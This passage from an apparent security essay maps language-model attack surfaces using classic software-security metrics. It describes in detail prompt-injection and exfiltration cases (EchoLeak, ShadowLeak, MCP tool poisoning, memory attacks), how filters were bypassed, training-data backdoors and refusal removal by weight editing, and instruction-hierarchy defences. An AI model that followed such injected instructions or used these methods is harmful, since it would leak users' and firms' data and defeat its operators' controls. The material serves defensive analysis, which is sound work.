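Comparing sets of attacks also doesn't measure how likely each attack is to succeed. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. If software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, any reply of a permitted length can follow any prompt. Every potential attack on one model is then a potential attack on every other model with the same vocabulary and length limits. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives a dangerous answer half the time from one that gives it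 once in a trillion attempts. Software often discards the least likely tokens, which makes some replies impossible, but the weights again determine which ones. To see the difference between two models, testers have to attack both and count how often the attacks succeed.

The theorem does apply if an operator keeps the weights and changes only the software around them. For example, an operator might run the same model with image uploads switched off. Every conversation possible without uploads is also possible with them, so the version with uploads has the larger attack surface in the sense Manadhata and Wing intended.

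### Layers as indirect entry points

Treating the whole model as one method may be too coarse. Manadhata and Wing also count indirect entry points, which are methods that receive outside data from another method, so an engineer could look for these inside $f$. A language model consists of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. If each layer is a method, the first is a direct entry point and all the others are indirect.

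If each layer has a ratio of 3, a model with 40 layers scores 120 and a model with 80 layers scores 240. The engineer could count individual neurons instead, which would bring the score into the millions. Either way, the score measures the model's size, and there is no reason to think that doubling the number of layers makes a model twice as easy to attack.

Identifying indirect entry points is useful in ordinary software because much of the code, such as a mail server's routines for reading the administrator's settings, never handles data from outsiders. Theisen and colleagues could narrow the search for vulnerabilities in Windows 8 because just under half of its program files appeared in crash reports. A similar list for a language model would include every layer, so it would not narrow the search.

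A typical language model processes text from left to right, so the numbers it computes for the firm's rules at the start do not depend on an email that comes later. This gives the rules some separation from the email, but the same layers process both with the same weights, and the next token depends on both. The metric does not capture this separation because it counts parts of the program rather than positions in the text.

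### What the model is supposed to do

Howard, Pincus and Wing locate vulnerabilities in behavior that the actual program allows but the intended program does not. They look for four kinds of difference: the actual program may have states that the design does not include, start in a state it should not start in, perform extra actions, or move between states in a way that the design forbids. When a programmer forgets a length check, for example, an engineer can point to the forbidden move from "the input is too long" to "run the extra characters as code".

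It is unclear what a language model's intended program would be. One candidate is the function $f_\theta$ itself, with exactly these weights. A jailbreak is then not a vulnerability, because the computer still evaluates the function correctly. The other candidate is the behaviour the developers wanted. A jailbreak does depart from that behaviour, but nobody has written down a complete description of it. For example, a rule against insulting people does not settle whether the model may write lines for a rude innkeeper in a play. Some readers would call those lines a successful attack and others would not. A full statement of intended behaviour would have to decide this case and every similar one in advance.

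The security researcher Thomas Dullien found the same dependence in ordinary software. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, he argues that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have been. He treats a program as an attempt to imitate an intended machine. At any moment, the computer may be in a state that corresponds to one of the intended machine's states, or on its way from one such state to another. Dullien calls any other state a *weird state*. Writing past the end of a region of memory can put a computer into a weird state. A language model that has just insulted someone is not in a weird state, because its memory contains the same kinds of tokens and intermediate results as after a polite answer.

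An engineer can still state some security requirements without describing all of a program's behaviour. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password, where both are 32-bit numbers. An attacker should do no better than guess, so the chance of obtaining another user's secret after $k$ messages should be at most

$$\frac{k}{2^{32}}$$

A developer could set a similar limit for a model that has a password in its instructions. But this is hard to do for a rule against helping people build weapons, because the model could give the same help in many different words, and someone would have to judge whether each answer counts as help.

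### Ten to the power of 5.3 million

People can type anything into a text box, and it is tempting to conclude that the metric fails because a language model has too many possible inputs. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the context window holds a million, the number of different inputs that fill the window is

$$200{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{5{,}300{,}000}$$

This is an enormous number, but ordinary programs have enormous numbers of inputs too. A network packet of 1,500 bytes can have

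$$256^{1{,}500} \approx 10^{3{,}600}$$

different contents, which is already far too many to test. A mail server also accepts messages that are much longer than one packet. A message of 2.2 million bytes, about the size of a photograph, has as many possible contents as the model's full context window. Manadhata and colleagues had no trouble measuring mail servers.

They had no trouble because their metric counted methods rather than inputs. A method is worth counting because it treats many inputs alike. The check in Howard's example divides all possible strings into those of up to 512 characters and those that are longer. An engineer who has read that line of code knows what will happen to every longer string without trying any of them. Packets have a similar structure, with the address and port number each in a fixed place.

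A language model has a few checks of this kind, such as the limit on the length of the input. But no line of its code separates requests for insults from requests for dialogue. Any distinction the model makes between them is in its weights, where an engineer cannot read it directly.

### Inputs as a formal language

In 2011, Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others argued that some programs are hard to secure because the inputs they accept are too complex. Their paper *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* treats a program's valid inputs as a *formal language*, a set of strings defined by exact rules. The code that handles input then has to act as a *recogniser*, accepting the strings in the language and rejecting the rest. This approach is known as *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec.

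Its main tool is a ranking of languages that the linguist Noam Chomsky devised. A language higher in the ranking takes a more powerful machine to recognise, as Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, explain:

| Kind of language | What the recogniser needs | Example | Is there a general test for whether two grammars define the same language? |
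|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Fixed-length packets | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack, to keep track of nesting | Lists inside lists | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | Working memory in proportion to the input | Internet packets with a length field | No |
| Turing-recognisable | A general-purpose computer | Web pages in HTML5 with style sheets | No |

For the most complex languages, input validity is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can classify every input correctly. Programmers who try to filter such inputs will keep missing some. The researchers call computational power a neglected dimension of the attack surface and count it as a kind of privilege, since an attacker who sends the right input can use whatever power the recogniser has. Designers should therefore choose the simplest input language that meets their needs.

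The last column of the table matters when two programs have to read the same message. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and the researchers tested one that contained several names in a row. The encryption library OpenSSL read only the first name, which belonged to the attacker's site. Internet Explorer also accepted it for two banks further down the list. Firefox accepted the certificate for every website because the last name was an asterisk.

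By this ranking, a language model's input seems very safe, because the valid inputs form a regular language. A few lines of code can recognise them by checking that the list of token numbers is short enough and that every number is in the vocabulary. But this check rejects almost nothing, and it accepts Willison's passage about owls, which ended with a request for a poem about a panda.

Sassaman and colleagues distinguish checking that an input is well formed from checking that it moves the program into a valid state. For a language model, nearly all the difficulty is in the second check. An engineer would like to accept only inputs that contain no instruction the model would wrongly follow, but nobody has a grammar for these. Programmers often make the task harder by improvising their checks. According to LangSec's summary of its approach, *The Tower of Babel*, these checks end up scattered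 throughout the program and do not match what the programmers assume to be safe. A model that has learned to refuse some requests is an extreme case, since the same weights both check and answer them.

Undecidability does not strictly apply here, because a model with a limited context window has a finite number of inputs, and someone could in principle run it on all of them. The same is true of a web browser, since every real computer has finite memory, which is why Dullien models all real software as finite machines. The argument is still sound as practical advice, because once inputs are complex enough, an engineer has no quicker way to find out what one will do than to run the program on it.

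The researchers' remedy for SQL injection was to define a small, safe part of the database language for each application and build a recogniser that accepts only that part. Developers can sometimes restrict a language model's input in the same way. A travel service that needs a date and a city can have users choose both from menus, so that no text written by a stranger reaches the model. This doesn't work for an assistant that summarises email, because it has to process the text strangers send.

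### Exploits as programs

Complex input is dangerous because an attacker can use it to program the target. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of `printf`, a standard C routine that inserts values into a template. One template code, which few programmers knew about, makes the routine write the number of characters printed so far into memory. If a program let a stranger supply the template, the stranger could write chosen numbers to memory that the programmer never meant to expose. An attacker who combines several such tricks has a small set of instructions made from the target's own code. Researchers call this a *weird machine*, and an exploit is a program for it.

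How much an attacker can do with a weird machine depends on how the program is implemented. Dullien wrote two versions of his server for passwords and secrets. One stores the password-secret pairs in a plain table, and the other stores them in a linked list, where each entry includes a pointer to the next. He then imagined an attacker who can stop the server at any moment and flip a single bit in its main memory.

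To attack the linked list, the attacker first stores and retrieves a few pairs to arrange the memory, then flips a bit so that one pointer is off by one position. The server now treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker submits that secret as a password, the server deletes the misaligned entry, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then submits this number and receives the victim's secret.

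Flipping a bit gives an attacker no real advantage against the plain table. Dullien proves that anything an attacker can achieve with the flip is also possible without it, in at most 10,000 extra steps. Yet both versions accept the same inputs, give the same outputs and can run with the same privilege, so Manadhata and Wing's metric would give them the same score. The metric therefore misses an important security difference between ordinary programs. This matters much more for language models, because their internal computation is nearly all there is to compare.

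The idea of a weird machine only partly fits language models. Dullien points out that sending input to a program is always a form of programming, but that this is unremarkable as long as the program can reach only the states its designer intended. An attacker therefore has to find a mistake in the program first. Attacking a language model does not require a mistake, because its developers built it to follow instructions in text, and an attacker uses the same instructions that customers use.

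Howard and colleagues call data that a program can run an *executable*, and the part of the program that runs it an *eval function*. Blocking email attachments prevents executables from reaching an eval function, and switching off macros in a word processor removes an eval function. In a language model, $f$ works like an eval function that takes all text as its argument. An engineer cannot switch off $f$ without switching off the model, and cannot sort the text beforehand into executables and harmless data.

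Bratus and colleagues recall a hoax from the days of plain-text email that warned of a virus called Good Times, which would strike anyone who read a certain message. Experts laughed because plain text could not take over a mail program. A few years later, mail programs began to display formatted messages with active content, and opening an email from a stranger became risky. If a language model reads the mail, plain text is enough to carry an attack.

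### Assuming the worst about every entry point

Manadhata and Wing's metric assumes that every method contains an exploitable flaw. This assumption suits language models better than it suits mail servers. It is pessimistic for ordinary software, where many methods may have no such flaw.

For a language model, it is sensible to start by assuming that some injected text will get through. Goodside's warning to GPT-3 about tricks did not stop the model from following the injected instruction, and neither did Willison's delimiters. If David C is right, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The assumption leaves out real differences between models, because an attack that works once in ten attempts is much more dangerous than one that works once in a million. But it focuses the designer on what the attacker could do next. For the model in the text box, that is limited to the effects of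 the text it produces.

### Tokenizers, image decoders and inference servers

Even a bare model needs some ordinary software to run. A *tokenizer* turns text into token numbers, and an image decoder turns image files into numbers the model can process. An *inference server* accepts requests over the network and runs the model on them. Programmers wrote all of this code, so an engineer can list its methods, channels and privileges.

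The software that serves a model also has ordinary bugs. One example is CVE-2025-62164, a flaw disclosed in November 2025 in the widely used inference server vLLM. Besides text, vLLM could accept prompts that a client had already converted into tables of numbers. Some of these tables used a compact format that stores only the nonzero entries and their positions. The library PyTorch had stopped checking these positions by default, and vLLM did not check them either. An attacker could send a table with impossible positions and make the server write outside the memory set aside for the table. This could crash the server and might have let the attacker run code on it.

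Howard's definition of a vulnerability works well here, because anyone can state the intended behaviour, which is that every position must lie inside the table. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1 by changing the server's code, without changing the model's weights. Counting entry points is also useful, since a server that accepts only text has one fewer than a server that also accepts tables of numbers.

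The software that reads a model's output can also have flaws. Many applications ask the model to reply in a fixed format so that another program can use the answer. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, reports that about 21 percent of customers' requests at Maitai, a company that passes requests on to language models, involved such a format. According to the paper, developers usually extend the code that reads these replies as customers ask for new features, and run it without isolating it from the rest of the application. An attacker who can influence what the model writes could then exploit a bug in that code through the reply.

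In their example, an operating system company lets users submit and vote on descriptions of pictures for the startup screen. An image model draws the most popular ones, and the company sends the pictures to everyone. If the code that displays startup pictures has a flaw, an attacker could try to word a description so that the model produces a picture that triggers it. The scenario is hypothetical, but von Hippel and Miyazono also mention a demonstrated attack on coding assistants, which uses invisible characters in configuration files to hide instructions that the model reads but a person checking the file can't see. This resembles a case in which OpenSSL and Firefox read different names from the same certificate.

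Language-theoretic security has a direct remedy for malformed replies. Software can check the model's possible next tokens against a grammar and allow only those that keep the reply valid, so the receiving program never gets a malformed one. The grammar cannot check whether the content is correct, so a payment form will still be valid if an attacker gets the model to enter the wrong account number.

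## Listing the entry and exit points of a deployed model

Once a language model has a harness around it, an engineer can count entry points again. Separate pieces of the harness's code add the user's message and the text of a web page to the model's input, and the operator can remove either piece without changing the other. The engineer searches the harness's code, as Manadhata and colleagues did with mail servers, for every place where it puts something into the model's input or acts on the model's output.

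For each entry point, the inventory should record who can write to it and how long the content lasts. Text in a file can still affect the model months later, so an attacker who can write to a file does not need to time the attack as carefully as one whose text disappears at the end of a conversation.

### An office assistant

Suppose the small firm extends the assistant that summarises its morning mail. The assistant now has six entry points:

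| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long the content lasts |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The firm's staff | Until the conversation ends |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows an address at the firm | Until someone deletes the email |
| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | As long as the page stays up |
| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights, including outside partners | Until someone edits it out |
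| Stored memory | The assistant, based on anything it has read | Across conversations, until someone clears it |
| Third-party tool description | The company that runs the tool | Until that company changes it |

The assistant can take four kinds of action: read the firm's mail, documents and calendar; fetch a web page; edit the calendar; and send email.

Outsiders can write directly to four of the six entry points. They cannot write directly to the memory, but the assistant may save a note about a stranger's email, and deleting the email does not delete the note. Under the software metric, the mailbox, the shared documents and the memory are all untrusted data items.

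### Text that arrives while the model runs

The user message is the only entry point that the office assistant has in common with a plain chatbot, and jailbreaks sent through it can work better when the model can take actions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o in which harmful requests succeeded 12 percent of the time in a chat window and 74 percent when the model controlled a web browser.

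Web pages let people who are not users attack the assistant. In one benchmark that Shahriar and colleagues cite, simple instructions planted on web pages diverted agents in up to 86 percent of cases, but the attackers reached their final goal in only 17 percent. The benchmark's designers called this "security by incompetence" because the agents often failed to finish the attacker's task. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so this protection has probably weakened.

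Documents in the collection that the harness searches last longer than a single visit to a web page, and an attacker needs to plant only a few passages among them. The AgentPoison attack altered fewer than 0.1 percent of the entries in an agent's knowledge base or memory. The agent retrieved the planted text in 81.2 percent of trials and carried out the attack in 62.6 percent.

Uploaded images need a separate entry in the inventory because a text filter cannot inspect them. Researchers made small changes to a patch of an image that could be used as desktop wallpaper or posted on social media. An agent that operated a computer through screenshots could capture the patch during an unrelated task and follow the attacker's instructions. The image remains a threat as long as it stays on the screen or the website.

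Tool results can include text from strangers even if the tool is trustworthy. For example, some companies use agents to manage their servers, and these agents read the server logs. Attackers who planted text in such logs succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on average against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

An attack can pass from one user to another through an agent's memory. In the MINJA attack, the attacker had no access to the memory store and only talked to the agent. The agent saved misleading records of these conversations and later retrieved them while working for someone else. The attack succeeded 76.8 percent of the time on average.

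In systems with several agents, each agent's messages are an entry point to the others. An attacker who controls one agent can write to its neighbours, and so can anyone who can alter messages on the way. In one study, researchers placed a hostile agent between the others to rewrite their messages, and the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in most arrangements. In another experiment, an injected instruction copied itself from agent to agent.

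Developers who reach a model through a programming interface can often change its sampling settings, which control how software picks each token. These settings contain no text and apply to a single request, but they can affect security. Shahriar and colleagues explain that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so settings that make the model less likely to open with a refusal can also make it comply.

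### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server. The harness requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and its input format. The harness puts this information into the model's input so that the model can decide when to call a tool.

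The company that runs an MCP server can write text that the model reads before it calls any tool, and the user usually doesn't see it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs with a tool that supposedly supplied a "Fact of the Day". Hidden instructions in the tool's description could make an agent send out the user's entire WhatsApp history. The user did not need to ask for a fact, because the description was already in the model's input.

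Acharya and Gupta put the number of registered tools at more than 177,000. The share that can change something outside the model, such as a file or an account, rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. These tools can do direct damage if an attacker gets the model to call them.

### Training data, fine-tuning and weights

Some entry points are open only before the model runs. Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, so anyone with a website may be able to add to the training data. A poisoned document affects the model's weights, and an operator cannot find and delete that effect as they could delete an email.

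*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

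The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016 percent of their training data. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

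Gibberish is a mild harm, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. The company also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous attack. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, including poisoned documents, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. Because of the poisoned documents, the models learned to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". An attacker who chose such a trigger would not need to send the agent anything, because the victim's own file paths would already contain it.

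When 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The smallest, with 600 million weights, did so on 13.1 percent. But this took 100 million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion, more than 200 times the number in the 250 documents. The largest model still produced the command sometimes when only 0.0005 percent of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. A small amount of text can therefore plant a dangerous behaviour too, though much less reliably.

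Fine-tuning services let customers train an existing model on their own examples. Both the customer and any contractor who supplies examples can write to this entry point. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and ran some of the same experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The customer may also be the attacker. In a study that Shahriar and colleagues cite, a fine-tuning set with 2 percent poisoned examples cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 94 percent to 4 percent.

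Anyone who can replace or edit the weights file controls the model. If only the developer runs the model, this means the developer's staff and anyone who breaks in. If the weights are public, anyone can change a copy and publish it under a similar name. Researchers have found that refusal depends largely on one pattern in a model's internal numbers, and that subtracting this pattern stops the model from refusing harmful requests. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places the weights in the trusted core, together with the system prompt, the software that confines tools, and the store of passwords and keys.

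### Where data leaves

The model's reply is an exit point even if only an employee sees it, because it can contain a link that carries data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put what it found into a link in invisible characters. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer showing links.

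Tool calls can send data out without the user clicking anything. The office assistant can send data through its email tool, or through a calendar entry that invites a guest from outside the firm. Acharya and Gupta describe an attack in which a malicious tool gets the agent to record its work with a logging tool, which then passes sensitive data to the attacker.

Fetching a web page sends data out as well as bringing it in. The owner of a site can see the full address that a visitor requests, so an attacker can get an agent to leak a secret by adding it to the end of the address. Researchers did this to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in an attack called ShadowLeak. They hid instructions in an email that told the agent to find sensitive data in the victim's Gmail inbox and visit an address containing that data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*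 (2026), the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the service's computers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers might not have seen it.

An inventory should also include traffic patterns. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. If a chatbot sends each token as soon as the model produces it, an eavesdropper can learn roughly how long each word is and guess at the topic. This is a side channel, so Manadhata and Wing's metric would not count it.

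### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their firm's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked.

The email first had to get into the model's input. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email that repeated the same instructions in many sections, each under a heading on an ordinary office topic, such as leave of absence. They got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI.

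The instructions were to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address. When an employee asked a question that brought up the email, Copilot included an image with that address in its reply. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything.

The researchers bypassed both of Microsoft's protections at this exit point. Copilot removed links to outside sites, except those written in a less common format that puts the address at the end of the text. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. This service forwarded the request to the attacker's server, which recorded the stolen data in its logs.

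*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and that nobody found evidence of criminals using it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Listing Copilot's users would not have revealed this danger, because only employees could open the chat window. The attacker needed both an entry point that accepted text from strangers and an exit point that strangers could observe. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's authority even when someone with less authority starts it. Similarly, Copilot had access to the firm's files while it processed an email from a stranger who did not.

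An engineer should therefore list pairs of entry and exit points as well. The office assistant has six entry points and can send data out through its replies, web requests, calendar invitations and emails, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Some are harmless, such as a user message that leads to a reply. An incoming email that leads to a web request deserves attention even if the firm considers each feature safe by itself.

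### How surveys divide the surface

Researchers have not agreed on how to divide the attack surface of an agent. Shahriar and colleagues list eight entry points: the user's query, the system prompt, retrieved documents, observations of the environment, tool responses, stored memory, messages between agents, and the agent's reflections on its work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count ten surfaces along the path from the user's request to the final action. Acharya and Gupta, who study only MCP, list four surfaces and 23 kinds of attack.

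Other researchers sort attacks by what the attacker can reach. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and distinguishes outsiders who plant content, people who can write to the user's input, and insiders who can alter the model or its memory. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests seven agents on 750 tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, with five attack surfaces at three levels of access. On average across all tasks, attacks succeeded 25 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the agent. For several agents, the rate exceeded 80 percent when the attacker could change tool results or the agent's governing instructions. The researchers gave themselves this access, so the figures do not show how hard it would be to obtain.

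These categories are useful as checklists, but the number of categories doesn't measure how exposed a particular system is. An inventory has to list the places where that system's harness takes in data. The office assistant doesn't communicate with other agents, so a category for them doesn't apply. A survey might group its web pages and email under one heading, but the inventory needs separate entries because different people can write to them.

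Shahriar and colleagues also counted which entry points researchers attacked in 74 papers, many of which covered more than one. The user's query and the system prompt together appeared in 56.8 percent of the papers. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17, messages between agents in only five, and the agent's own reflections in none. Of the 25 papers that presented benchmarks, 14 tested tool responses but only one tested stored memory.

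Shahriar and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this, because anyone can attack a chat window without setting up tools or a memory. A lack of papers on an entry point is therefore not evidence that it is safe. The count excludes 12 papers that did not describe an attack through a particular channel, such as some on training-data poisoning, so the eight categories leave out most attacks that can happen before a model runs.

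### Tools that change after the inventory

The entry points of an agent that uses MCP can change while it is running, whereas a mail server's stay the same until someone installs a new version or changes its settings. The agent requests its list of tools at runtime, and that list can differ from the one the engineer saw. An MCP server can add a tool, or rewrite a tool's description after the user has approved it. Acharya and Gupta found that none of the three benchmarks they compared fully tested for such changes after approval.

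To find out what text a tool puts into the model's input, an engineer has to connect to the tool's server and request the tool's definition. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) presents a census of the public MCP registry from August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records included tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

Version numbers are not a reliable sign of change either. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over more than two months. Seven tools later gave different answers, although every recorded version number stayed the same. Such changes can be innocent, as with one of the seven tools, which reported current conditions. But an engineer who checked only the version numbers would have missed a hostile change.

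The protocol also changes. A specification dated 28 July 2026 made MCP stateless, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) examines the effects. An inventory from before that date may list harness-server sessions that no longer exist.

It is unclear how often engineers should repeat an inventory. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked the descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days, notes that earlier audits, including one of 67,057 servers, gave no interval. Rechecking only the servers that have changed before would save work, but it misses too many changes in the others. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and rechecking all servers periodically. This would reveal a rewritten description, but a server can return hostile text from a tool whose description has not changed, so tool results need a separate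 entry in the inventory.

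## Assigning privilege to text with an instruction hierarchy

The secretary may ask the office assistant to send an email, but a stranger who emails the mailbox may not. On an ordinary computer, an engineer would give the two people accounts with different privileges. Since 2024, developers have tried to train an equivalent into language models, called an *instruction hierarchy*. Under this rule, when instructions conflict, the model should follow those from the more trusted source.

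### How an operating system enforces privilege

A processor has at least two modes. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, where code may do anything the machine can do. Other programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks some instructions, such as those that control the disk directly. To read a file, a program in user mode has to call the operating system, which checks whether the program's account may read that file.

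The operating system keeps the record of a program's account in memory the program cannot write to, so the program cannot change it. An attacker who takes over the program still cannot open a forbidden file, however many times they request it, unless the operating system itself has a flaw.

The harness labels each piece of text with its source, but no separate component inside the language model checks these labels before the text affects the answer. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a computer on which every instruction runs in kernel mode. The harness can still block a tool call that the model has produced, but this restricts the tool and leaves all the text with the same privilege.

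In 1977, Kenneth Biba set out the rule that input of low integrity must not change anything of higher integrity, as Bolliger and Jäger (2026) recall in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. An instruction hierarchy applies the same rule to text, so a web page, for example, must not change what a firm has told its assistant to do. Getting a model to follow the rule is the difficult part.

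### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and the other researchers at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and the results of tools last. If the model ignored every instruction from the lower ranks, users couldn't ask for anything, so the researchers distinguished between *aligned* and *misaligned* instructions. If a system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a request to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned, and so is an unrelated question about fluid dynamics.

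For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message is a request for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot and output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is a list of the verbs, including "output".

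For web pages, the researchers trained a second model to write injections into search results, rewarding it when the injections worked. They then trained the original model to give the answer it would have given without the injections. They treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned, which is simpler than deciding which ones a user might want the model to follow.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. The examples improved resistance to system message extraction by 63 percent and to jailbreaks by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Training also worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the system message. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and the researchers expected that powerful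 attacks would still succeed.

### The rule for conflicts

OpenAI has since separated its own messages from those of the companies that build on its models. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the present order:

$$\text{system} \succ \text{developer} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{tool}$$

For example, suppose a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a student asks it for the solution to $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$. The model should help the student factor the equation instead of giving the solution.

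OpenAI also ranks the policies in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can generally override the default against abuse.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts exactly. Write $A_0$ for everything the model could reply, and $S_i$ for the replies that would satisfy the source at rank $i$. Working down from the highest rank, the model goes from one allowed set to the next as follows, where $\cap$ keeps only the replies that are in both sets:

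$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_{i-1} & \text{if the two sets have no reply in common} \\ A_{i-1} \cap S_i & \text{if they have at least one} \end{cases}$$

Each source can narrow the set of allowed responses, but only if at least one response remains. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for a reply only in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reply only in English. The system message limits the set to replies without the PIN, and the user's request then limits it to those in Spanish. None of the remaining replies is in English, so the model ignores the web page's instruction.

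The rule does not stop every injection by itself. Suppose a stranger's email asks the office assistant to add a link to its summary. A summary with a link is still a summary, so the demand is compatible with the secretary's request and the rule would allow it. Excluding the link requires an added premise, either that an email has no authority to make demands or that the secretary's request permits only what it asks for.

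Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, add such a premise by requiring actions to stay within the scope that higher-ranked sources have authorised. They also show why nobody can permanently sort text into instructions and data. In their example, an outsider emails to ask when a company will release its next model. An assistant asked to summarise the inbox would only report the question, but one asked to answer the emails would treat it as a request to act on, which may conflict with a rule against sharing project details.

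### IH-Challenge

Guo and the other researchers, also at OpenAI, wanted to train the hierarchy into a newer model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They faced three difficulties. A model may break a rule because the task is too hard for it, even if it ranked the instructions correctly. A second model judges the responses, and the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. And a model can earn rewards by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

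The researchers therefore chose tasks that are easy apart from the conflict:

| Kind of task | What the trusted message requires |
|---|---|
| Single constraint | One rule, such as using the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN |
| Multiple constraints | Two to six such rules at once |
| Dependent on the input | Finding something in a message, such as the latest city name, and reporting it in a fixed format |
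| Against needless refusal | Answering a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as one for a password that is not confidential |

A short Python program grades each response, for instance by searching it for the PIN. The program checks only whether the response follows the trusted message's rule, so it works whatever the attacker writes. A language model drafted the tasks, the graders, and sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers discarded any task whose grader got the samples wrong, and reviewed the rest by hand.

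An attacker model without safety guardrails writes the less trusted message. It tests each draft on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the grader reports a violation, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then responds several times to the final version and earns a reward for each response that passes. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

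Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original:

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Robustness on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Correct responses when system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
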